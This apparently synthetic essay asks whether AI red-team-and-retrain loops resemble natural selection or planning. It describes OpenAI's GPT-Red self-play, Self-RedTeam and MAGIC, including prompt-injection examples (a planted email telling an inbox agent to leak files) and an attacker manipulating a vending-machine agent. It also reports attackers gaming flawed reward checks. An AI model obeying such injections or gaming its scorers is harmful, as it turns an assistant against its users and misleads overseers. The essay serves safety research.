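# Natural selection and planning as models of AI red-team-and-retrain loops

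## Selection, planning and the loop that raises the question

Natural selection and planning can both produce designs that suit their circumstances very well. In natural selection, organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the traits of the successful ones become common. The process never contains a picture of the finished wing or eye. An engineer designing a bridge, by contrast, calculates how several designs would carry the load, then builds the one she expects to work best. Someone who saw only the finished product might not be able to tell which process had produced it.

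Companies that develop AI systems use a process that resembles both natural selection and planning. They attack a model to find out where it misbehaves, retrain it on what they found, and attack it again. As in natural selection, behaviour that fails the tests tends to disappear and behaviour that passes tends to stay. But people, and increasingly AI models, also think ahead about what to attack and what to change. Which resemblance is stronger matters for safety, because a process that can foresee obstacles to its goal is dangerous in different ways from one that works by trial and survival.

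### Terms

An *optimization process* is anything that reliably moves a system towards outcomes that rank high on some measure, whether or not it represents that measure anywhere. A household thermostat is one, because it runs the heating for longer when a window is open and so keeps the room near twenty degrees.

*Selection* means trying variants in the world and keeping more of those that do well. For example, when someone mows a lawn every week, the tall dandelions lose their heads before they set seed, and the low ones don't. After enough summers, most of the dandelions flower below the height of the blades. The owner wanted short grass, not short dandelions, and nobody had to work out what a short dandelion would look like.

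Unlike the dandelions, the thermostat has a dial. The dial's setting is a *goal representation*, a part of the system that stands for the outcome and steers the behaviour, so that changing it changes what the system brings about. The thermostat has no *world model*, an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of different actions. A commuter has one. She knows that the bridge jams at half past eight and that the ring road is longer but clear. If she wants to be at work by nine, estimates how long each route would take and drives the better one, she is a *planner*, a system that represents a goal, predicts the results of possible actions with a world model, and acts on the comparison. A commuter who takes the ring road because her father always did isn't planning, even if she arrives just as punctually.

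The planning commuter *searches* before she leaves, meaning that she generates and compares options. Search can also happen in the world, as when somebody tries on six pairs of shoes. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try again, and only the final output counts. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one flight, and every turn affects what it can do next. By this definition, natural selection and the search inside a chess program are both selection. For red teaming it is clearer to keep them apart, because natural selection works on organisms that really lived, while the chess program mostly considers moves that nobody ever plays. "Selection" is therefore better reserved for trials in the world, with "search" as the broader term.

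Demski's examples also show that goals, models and search need not occur together. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment with no apparent target represented inside it. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and still steer by formula, without comparing options as a chess program does. One process can also build another of a different kind. Evolution tested genes through the survival or death of organisms, and some of the resulting organisms can plan.

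### Training, retraining and red teaming

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *weights*. To train it, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world. It will also continue almost any text, including some that its developer would prefer it not to continue.

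Further training shapes how the model behaves. In *fine-tuning*, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, usually called the "reward", and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer retrains the model. A model in use can draw on the text of the current conversation, and some systems keep notes between conversations, but neither changes the weights.

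*Red teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. With a language model, the attacker may be a person or another model, and the attack is often just text, such as a forbidden request presented as fiction. The model under attack is the defender. If seven of a hundred attacks succeed, the *attack success rate*, counted per attack, is seven per cent. The developer then retrains the defender, often on the attacks that worked, and tests it again. An *update loop* is a repeated cycle of testing a system and changing it based on the results.

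### Drexler's services

The question of what kind of thing such a loop is grows out of an older argument about whether advanced AI has to take the form of agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that it does not. Much of the earlier writing had pictured a superintelligent AI as a single agent with lasting goals that improves itself by rewriting itself. Drexler starts instead from research and development, the process that produces AI systems. R&D consists of many fairly narrow technical tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. AI technology then improves faster and faster without any single agent improving itself.

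On Drexler's account, this process produces services. Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task with limits on its results, resources and running time. In a 2018 talk of the same name, Drexler used translation as the model example. A superb translator of books would need to know about history, chemistry and human motives, and might know more about all of them than any person does. It would still be a function from one string of characters to another, and its job would end once it had produced the translation.

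Agents are products in this picture. Drexler said in the talk that the term has no sharp definition, but that he would use it for a system best thought of as directed toward goals, which does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car would qualify, as would many other useful systems, most of them with limited jobs. Drexler denies that progress depends on building an agent with open-ended goals, or that such an agent would offer much that a collection of services, including the service of developing new services, could not.

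The safety argument depends on tasks being bounded. Drexler argues that a system has reason to protect itself and gather resources if its goals concern the future and have indefinite scope, not under almost any goal, as is commonly feared. A system whose only task is to translate a given sentence gains nothing by seizing a data centre, however intelligent it is. Stronger optimization can also help if developers penalize computation and side effects, because effort spent on anything other than the task then counts against the system. Drexler compares this to vehicles built for one purpose, such as a racing car that cannot carry a load of passengers.

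He also insists on separating the levels of development. Developers build a reinforcement learning system, which produces a trained agent or sometimes something that is not an agent. Reward guides the training, but this does not imply that either the product or the training system wants reward. Shah accepts the distinction between learning and performing but thinks it misses part of the worry, since a trained system with access to external memory might learn or plan while in use.

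In his report, Drexler contrasts biological organisms, which succeed by reproducing and need to act in the world on their own behalf, with engineered systems, which succeed by being fit for a purpose and need not be agents. Yet he also describes reinforcement learning algorithms as competing in an evolutionary process, in which developers keep, modify or discard them. That process is close to *breeding*, meaning selection in which a party with foresight chooses the criteria and decides what to copy.

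The evidence on this picture since 2019 is mixed. Single language models now do a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to the view of Shah, who doubted that structured collections of services would keep up with systems trained end to end. But companies still adapt those models to particular jobs, and training a model is still largely separate from running it.

### Opponents who adapt

Drexler's scheme includes plenty of testing. He expects AI to take over tasks including monitoring deployed systems, assessing feedback and making upgrades, and he counts adversarial red-team testing by independent systems as an advantage of the services approach. He also argues for services partly on the grounds that a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to extensive testing before release.

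That works best when the task stays the same. French grammar, for example, does not change in response to the translator. But spammers can see which messages a filter blocks and rewrite them until some get through, and people seeking help with weapons can do the same with requests that a chat model refuses. A defence that passed every test in March may therefore fail in April, even if the model's weights have not changed. The developer has to keep looking for new failures and retraining for as long as opponents keep trying.

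The objection is that this undoes the bounds. Each version of the filter is still a bounded service, but the whole arrangement of attackers, scorers and training runs is what persists and responds to the opponents. It takes in information about failures and changes the defender, and the share of attacks that succeed falls, with no agreed end date. This sounds a lot like an agent with a long-term goal. If it is one, the agent is the process rather than the product, and proving that every product is bounded would not reduce the danger.

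Drexler answers a closely related objection, that the services together amount to one big agent. He points out that a system of rational agents need not behave as a rational agent itself. Its members can compete or criticise one another's proposals, and a client can consult one of them and then its rival, which is impossible with a single mind. A red-team loop fits this description fairly well, since attacker and defender have opposed objectives by design. Drexler grants that a large system may drift towards preserving itself or acquiring resources. He calls such drifts tropisms, as biologists call a plant's bending towards light, and thinks it a mistake to equate them with a will, just as it would be to equate similar drifts in an ecosystem or an economy with one.

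A system may plan even if it need not maximize any single quantity. A firm employs both salesmen and auditors, whose aims conflict, and still makes plans and carries them out. But the objection does not establish that the system is an agent either. It infers an agent from persistence, feedback and steady movement in one direction, and natural selection can have all of these without representing any goal. Drexler himself writes that "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents", and wants safety researchers to study how evolutionary pressures could produce strategic behaviour in systems that are nominally not agents.

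A developer could try to avoid endless retraining by letting the defender adapt while in use, but this creates a different problem for the services view. In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Richard Ngo observes that a system able to pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient, because nobody would need to keep retraining it. But he thinks it would then be the sort of general agent that people were originally worried about, and no longer a service. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues more broadly, on economic grounds, that AIs that only compute and advise will be less capable and less valuable than AIs that act and learn for themselves.

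It is also unclear whether people or AI would run the loop. Drexler expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, where there is time to weigh options, but he concedes that competition favours AI control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. Repairing a defence while attackers probe it looks more like missile defence than strategic planning. Ngo expects efficiency to push people out of the process in any case. He worries particularly about an overseer, a service that combines and directs the other services, because it would need broad knowledge of the world, skill at planning and perhaps a very long horizon. Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, and the dispute would then be over whether such an overseer could compete. An automated manager of a red-team loop would be an overseer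 of this kind.

### Whether the loop optimizes, and whether it plans

"Is the loop an agent?" therefore combines two questions, whether the loop optimizes and whether it plans. The first is about outcomes, so an observer can investigate it from outside by checking whether the share of attacks that succeed falls reliably, from different starting points, and for attacks not used in training. The second is about how those outcomes come about. For the loop to plan, something in it would have to represent the goal and predict the effects of various changes to the defender, and the choice of change would have to depend on those predictions.

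Whether a loop optimizes and whether it plans are separate questions. Natural selection optimizes without planning, and a loop full of careful forecasting could leave attackers succeeding as often as before, because its model of them was wrong or because they moved faster. Planning may also happen in only one part of the loop. The engineers who choose the tests surely plan, but the retrained model may also pick up habits that nobody planned. In the same way, the lawn's owner planned to have short grass, but mowing also selected for short dandelions. Whether a given habit was planned depends on what the loop varies, what it scores and what it keeps.

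## Describing the loop: what varies, what is scored, what is kept

Five parts of a loop matter when asking whether it selects or plans: what varies, who or what proposes the variants, what scores them, what the loop retains, and who decides on the next round. On a mowed lawn, the height of the dandelions varies, and chance genetic differences produce the variants. The mower scores them. The surviving plants' seeds carry the result into the next year, and the owner decides each week whether to mow again.

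Suppose the owner notices the short dandelions and lowers the blades. If the loop includes her, the height of the blades also varies, and she proposed the change after thinking about it. If the loop includes only the mower and the weeds, the change comes from outside, like a change in the weather. Both descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different questions.

There are at least four ways to draw the boundary of a red-team loop: around a single weight update, a training run of many updates, a series of model releases, or the whole developer, including its staff. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a good example because the company has described both the fast loop that trained the attacker and the slow loop that uses it to train products.

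### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Researchers have used language models to attack other language models since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as training an attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed defender. Such an attacker can find failures, but somebody still has to retrain the defender, and the attacker then faces a model it has never trained against.

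GPT-Red's training changes both the attacker and the defender at once. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mostly looks for *prompt injections*, which are instructions meant to turn a model against the people it is working for. In a direct injection, a message in the conversation is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in something the model reads while doing a task. For example, an assistant summarising a user's inbox might open an email containing an instruction to send the user's private files to a stranger.

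The attacker works under rules meant to keep it realistic. In indirect attacks, it can change either one tool result, such as a web page, or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instructions. It cannot see the defender's weights, and it gets a limited number of tries.

*Self-play* is training in which models improve by competing with each other or with copies of themselves. Each round of GPT-Red's self-play has seven steps:

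1. The training program picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, some files and one of several defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, and gives the attacker a goal (such as getting the defender to leak a password) and some information about the task.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
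4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task from that point.
6. It computes a reward for each side.
7. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the attacker and the defender in the light of those rewards.

The third step contains a small loop of its own. To see how much it helps, Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker making independent tries with the same attacker making the same number of tries but seeing the defender's previous response before each new one. Seeing the responses let the attacker break more of the test cases, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. The attacker's weights were fixed, so all of the improvement came from what it could read in its own working notes.

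In the sixth step, the attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. The attacker is rewarded if its attack obeys the rules and achieves its goal, while the defender must both ignore the attack and finish its user's task. An assistant that ignores a planted email but never summarises the inbox as asked has defeated the attacker without earning its own reward. Requiring both is sensible because a defender could otherwise avoid every attack by doing nothing.

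Other scenarios use other rewards. For direct injections, a program can often check whether the defender broke a rule, and one side's win is often the other's loss. For *jailbreaks*, attempts to get forbidden help from a model, a scoring guide measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, a score the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower.

These scores can be wrong. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous instructions or quirks in the automatic checks, so that a harmless answer counted as a failure. The attacker earns the same reward for these false failures as for real ones, so a rising attacker score is only a rough measure of an increase in real failures.

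OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run.

### Does it help if the attacker learns too?

Training two models at once is expensive and could easily go wrong. Wallace and colleagues used smaller runs, separate from the one that produced GPT-Red, to test its benefits. The defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series, the attacker was an internal model without the usual training to refuse, and the tasks were direct injections.

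They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first had fixed weights and wrote attacks without testing them, the second had fixed weights but could test drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. On tests kept out of training, the defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up resisting the largest share of attacks. During training, the learning attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another.

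A pattern like that could be progress, or the two models could be cycling through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can always switch to whatever beats her opponent's last move without getting any better at the game. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing saved copies of the attacker from different points in training against saved copies of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all of the defenders, old and new. An attacker that was only cycling would have done worse against defenders it no longer faced in training. This is the right check to run, though it covers only one task.

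The number of defenders also matters. In early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is expected, since an attack that keeps working keeps earning reward, and the attacker earns nothing extra for trying a different one. The researchers therefore added defenders with different strengths. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not work on the others, so the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each defender.

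The single-defender run could not have fixed the narrowing itself, because it could change the weights of the attacker and the defender but could not add another defender. The researchers saw the result, worked out what was probably wrong and changed the set-up. The training run alone got stuck, so the loop detected the problem and recovered only if the researchers are counted as part of it.

### The slower loop

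According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but keeps GPT-Red from the public because it deliberately trained GPT-Red to do harm.

OpenAI had done this before on a smaller scale. Wallace and colleagues write that the company had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's announcement says this began with GPT-5.3. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was also using an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find vulnerabilities in its browser agent.

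The slow loop therefore runs across releases. OpenAI trains an attacker against its existing models, uses the attacks to train the next model, and can then train the next attacker against that model. Wallace and colleagues hope for what they call a flywheel, in which each more robust model gives the next attacker more to learn from.

GPT-Red did well on attack tasks it had not trained on. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in injecting prompts into AI agents, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. It also succeeded against a live agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to fifty cents, order an expensive item to sell for the same amount, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution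 that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would never try.

GPT-5.6's results as a defender need more careful interpretation because they varied widely between tests. The hardest tests used material that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. It also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and held out the coding-agent area entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set.

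In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked each production model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition scenarios, writing new attacks as it went. Its success rate per attempt fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The two results are compatible because the first includes attacks that the developers picked for their strength, while the second averages over everything GPT-Red tried.

An attacker who can try many times may have a good chance of succeeding even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the example illustrates why it matters whether an attack success rate counts attempts or cases. However, Wallace and colleagues ran the exercise without the extra safeguards a real product has,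 so they expect real attackers to do worse than GPT-Red did.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because the competitors wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt to it. On one difficult class of direct injections, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not get worse.

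I would expect most of this improvement to come from the GPT-Red attacks, but the comparison cannot prove it.

Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier releases, which differ from it in many other ways, rather than with a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. The small self-play runs isolate the effect of a learning attacker much better, but they use smaller models and simpler tasks.

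Wallace and colleagues say that all of their tests contain some wrong labels, ambiguous cases or faulty rewards, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. They add that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, and they describe robustness as far from solved.

OpenAI has since run another round of the loop. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra's training as a continuation of the GPT-Red approach. Resistance to indirect injections, averaged over attempts, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to direct ones reached 99.99%. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them, so the tests change between rounds as well as the models.

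Later releases are not always more robust, however. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which reached ChatGPT in October, scored 97.13% and 95.80% on indirect injections, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. A series of releases branches into models of different sizes and prices, and developers want more than robustness from each.

Testing a defender with the attacker that trained it can also overstate its robustness, because the defender may have learned that attacker's patterns. For Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra still refused at high rates, which is better evidence of general robustness than the same result against an attacker used in training.

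### One model or two

GPT-Red uses separate models for the attacker and defender, whereas Self-RedTeam, built by Liu and colleagues, uses a single set of weights for both. In the attacker role, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

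Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. It penalises the defender for refusing a harmless request and rewards the attacker for making one look suspicious enough to be refused.

Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem assumes that a scoring model rates each exchange from −1 to 1, that zero or more counts as safe, and that a plain refusal always scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender's expected score is then at least zero on every prompt. Its average score must be at least zero, since it could get zero by always refusing. No prompt can give the defender an expected score below that average, because the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt.

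The argument describes the game's equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. "Safe" also means only what the scoring model rates as safe, so a scoring mistake would persist even at an exact equilibrium.

In their experiments, self-play cut attack success on a difficult benchmark of disguised harmful requests from 74.2% to 37.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training the model only as a defender, on a fixed collection of attacks, cut it to 50.5%. Much as in OpenAI's single-defender runs, attackers trained against a fixed defender became repetitive. One tactic made up 86.3% of their attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play.

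Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, argue that if the attacker and defender share weights, the two roles pull those weights in opposite directions. They therefore use two models, training the defender while the attacker stays fixed and then the reverse. Before this alternating training begins, they also have to train the attacker to attack, because an ordinary chat model tends to refuse.

Wen and colleagues tested both systems on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The first four rows give attack success rates, where lower is better, and the last row gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

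| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful requests | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| HarmBench, with an automated attacker that revises its prompts | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| X-Teaming, attacks over several messages | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

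MAGIC looks far better in the first two rows, but the judge there was Qwen3Guard, the classifier that also supplied MAGIC's training rewards. Liu and colleagues mainly trained Self-RedTeam with a different classifier. In the HarmBench row, where the judge was an OpenAI model, MAGIC's lead shrinks to under seven points. The X-Teaming row counts a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any of ten strategies works, and by that measure both models still fail on most requests.

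Another result from Wen and colleagues complicates the case for learning attackers. When they kept the attacker fixed and trained only the defender, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than the full system's 19.8%. But that defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in another test, against 94.5% for the full system. In this experiment, the learning attacker made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but not harder to break. A developer may value that improvement just as much.

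The choice between one model and two also changes what the loop keeps. Self-RedTeam ends with a single model trained on both attack and defence, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker. GPT-Red and MAGIC end with two models, so the developer can keep the attacker private.

### Where to draw the boundary

The right boundary for the loop depends on the concern, and a wider one is not automatically better. If the loop includes OpenAI's staff, something in it certainly plans, because people plan, but that would be true however the training worked. If the loop is a single weight update, it ends before anyone could see a trend. The training run is the right place to look for habits a defender might pick up, since that is where its weights change. Finding out who would notice a bad habit, or who could stop the process, requires looking at the releases and the people behind them.

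The table below fills in the five parts for GPT-Red at each boundary.

| Part | One weight update | The self-play run | The series of releases | OpenAI with its staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The attack and the defender's response | The weights of the attacker and the defenders | The production model and the attacker, version by version | Training methods, scenarios, tests and safeguards |
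| Who or what proposes the variants | The attacker, after trying out drafts, and the defender, by responding | The reinforcement learning algorithm | Researchers, with attacks from GPT-Red | Researchers, after studying earlier results |
| What scores them | Rule checks, then programs and judge models | The same rewards, over many scenarios | Held-out attacks, new attacks by GPT-Red, and tests of ordinary ability and needless refusal | Internal and outside evaluations, and the judgement of staff |
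| What the loop retains | Small changes to the weights | The finished attacker | The released model, the attacker and old attacks for later tests | Methods, scenarios, data and experience |
| Who decides on the next round | The training program | The training program, until staff end the run | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff and managers |

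## Recognising selection: improvement without a represented goal

Every column of that table lists something that varies, something that scores it and something that lasts into the next round. Biologists use much the same list to decide whether a population will evolve by natural selection. The version that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

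1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment.
3. Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

These are usually called variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance. *Fitness* means how strongly the process tends to keep and copy a variant, and it need not match anyone's idea of quality. On a mowed lawn, short dandelions are fitter than tall ones. In GPT-Red's training, an attack that passed the automatic checks without working was as fit as one that worked.

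The conditions don't specify how inheritance works, so it could be through genes or through habits that children copy from their parents. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population grows, although neither strain takes anything from the other.

Even single molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA with an enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new copies. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and some of the resulting molecules were copied faster. Ordinary RNA and a resistant mutant both doubled in one minute, but when the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes and the mutant took 2.0. If equal amounts of the two had kept doubling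 at these slower rates for an hour, the mutant would have outnumbered ordinary RNA by about 40,000 to one. Selection can therefore produce what looks like a solution to the problem of the chemical, even though a test tube of RNA has nowhere to store a description of that problem.

Inheritance is the condition people most easily overlook. Suppose a thousand people each toss a coin, and only those who get heads may toss again. After five rounds, about thirty people remain, but they are no more likely than anyone else to get heads on the sixth toss. Similarly, if a developer tries many versions of a model on a noisy test and keeps the best scorer, that version may only have been lucky.

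The conditions also have a gap, which the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha has pointed out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* explains, tall parents might have both more offspring and taller offspring on average without the population getting any taller. This happens if the tall parents with large families are the ones whose children don't resemble them. Okasha therefore asks for a direct link between how many offspring a parent has and what those offspring are like. For a red-team loop, that means checking whether the retrained model shows the behaviour that did well, rather than assuming that training passed it on.

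### How quickly a small advantage spreads

If copies are exact and each variant's fitness stays the same, a simple formula gives the effect of one round of selection. Biologists call it the replicator rule:

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 1.1 copies for every one left by its rival. The mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.001. After one round, the variant's share is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or just under 1.1%, a change that an observer would probably miss.

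The ratio of the variant to its rival starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 every round. After about 48 rounds, it has grown by a factor of 99 and the two are equally common. Another 48 rounds bring the variant to 99%. Its share therefore rises slowly at first, rises fastest near 50%, where it gains about 2.4 percentage points a round, and then levels off.

The calculation used only the current shares and the number of copies each variant leaves. No part of the process represents the halfway point, the final winner or even the previous round, though someone who saw only the middle of this curve might well describe the variant as taking over, or the process as driving towards that result.

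Selection works much faster when the advantage is larger. In a case Lewontin cites, evening primrose pollen carrying one version of a gene fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposed this, the share of the weaker version would fall roughly tenfold in 2.3 generations.

Chance also matters in small populations. If the population has only a hundred members, the variant at 1% is a single individual, and in standard models a lone variant with a 10% advantage still dies out about four times in five. The replicator rule is therefore a good description of a training run that scores millions of answers, but a poor description of a company choosing among three candidate models.

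### Changes made in copying

The replicator rule ignores changes that happen during copying. George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, found an equation that includes them. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, it is:

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an individual's score on some trait, such as height, and w is the number of copies it leaves. W is the average number of copies, and ΔZ is the change in the population's average score from one round to the next. Δz is the difference between an individual's score and the average score of its copies. E is the average over all individuals in the old population.

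The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between the number of copies and the score. It is positive if high scorers tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if scores have no linear relation to copying. The copying term, E(w × Δz), which biologists call transmission bias, measures how much copies' scores differ from their originals' on average, giving more weight to originals with many copies.

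For example, if two equally common variants score 60 and 80, and the first leaves one copy while the second leaves three, the average score before copying is 70 and the average number of copies, W, is 2. The covariance of copies and score is the average of their product, (1 × 60 + 3 × 80) / 2 = 150, minus the product of their averages, 2 × 70 = 140, which is 10. Dividing by W shows that selection raises the average score by 5 points, from 70 to 75. Counting the copies confirms this, since one 60 and three 80s average 75.

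Now suppose an editor improves every copy by 4 points. The copying term is (1 × 4 + 3 × 4) / 2 = 8, and dividing by 2 gives another 4 points. The new average is 79, with selection contributing 5 points of the rise and editing 4.

Foresight in producing variants would show up in the copying term. *Blind variation* means changes produced without information about which will help. Some copying errors raise the score and others lower it. In a design that already works, most of them probably lower it, so the copying term should be around zero or negative. *Directed variation* means changes proposed because something predicts they will help. If the predictions are any good, copies will be better than their originals on average before anyone has tested them, and the copying term will be positive.

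However, a positive copying term can arise without prediction. A photocopier that darkens every page, for example, would raise the average darkness of its copies. The editor who added 4 points might also have followed a fixed rule that happened to suit this test. To show that variation is directed, an observer would need to find that the edits change sensibly when the problem changes.

Foresight can also enter Price's equation through the selection term. A dog breeder might choose which puppies to breed from by forecasting what buyers will want in five years. Her planning appears in the equation only as differences in how many offspring the dogs leave, just as the effects of a harsh winter would.

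The split between the terms also depends on how often the observer takes the average. If a developer makes a hundred random changes to a model, tests them all and releases the best, an observer who records every trial will find a large selection term. One who compares only successive releases sees a single parent with a single, better copy, so the whole improvement falls in the copying term. That observer could easily mistake the result of selection for inspired design.

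The Price equation holds for any population whose members can be matched with their copies, so the fact that a loop fits it does not show whether the loop is more like evolution or a statistician updating her beliefs. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the equation to put natural selection, Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's weights, into one form. In that form, each change is a force scaled by a metric, plus a bias and some noise. This is useful for comparing algorithms.

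### Evolution as a mindless designer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described natural selection in his 2007 essay *An Alien God*. The god of the title is evolution, which made the living things that people once thought a god had made, but has no mind and no concern for them.

Foxes seem well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits seem well designed to escape foxes. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an engineer building a toaster, who would not include one part to carry electricity to the coils and another to stop it getting there. He explains the conflict by saying that no single process designed both animals. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits become more common among foxes, genes that help rabbits escape become more common among rabbits, and each breeding population has its own separate process of evolution.

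He also rejects the idea that evolution favours whatever would be helpful, as though an "Evolution Fairy" looked over the animals and handed out improvements. A rattlesnake's rattle may help hikers, but it spread because snakes with better rattles left more descendants. Old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out. A painless death would not harm the species, but genes for one would leave no extra copies, because these elephants have finished breeding. Similarly, if the tests in a training loop score only whether a defender leaks a password, they put no direct pressure on it to refuse politely.

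Yudkowsky's best evidence that evolution lacks foresight is the human eye. The light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that serve them, and the nerves pass back through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. Turning the cells around would help only if the nerves changed too. An animal with only one of these changes would be blind and would probably leave no offspring, however good the finished eye might have been. An engineer could make both changes at once, or accept a worse design temporarily to reach a better one.

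Some of this transfers badly to red teaming. GPT-Red's attacker and defender are as opposed as the fox and the rabbit, but OpenAI set them against each other on purpose, so conflict between parts may be part of a system's design. Awkward leftovers are also weak evidence of selection, because engineers often keep an old component when replacing it would cost too much.

We can predict from the argument about the eye that selection alone will not normally carry a population through a lower-scoring stage to a higher-scoring one. Small populations sometimes get through such a stage by chance, but a loop that did so regularly would need another explanation.

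### Treating organisms, or selection itself, as agents

It is hard to write about selection without making it sound like a person. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* separates two versions of this habit. Wilson's review of the book describes one as applying the language of agents to the products of natural selection, and the other as applying it to the process. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second usually misleading.

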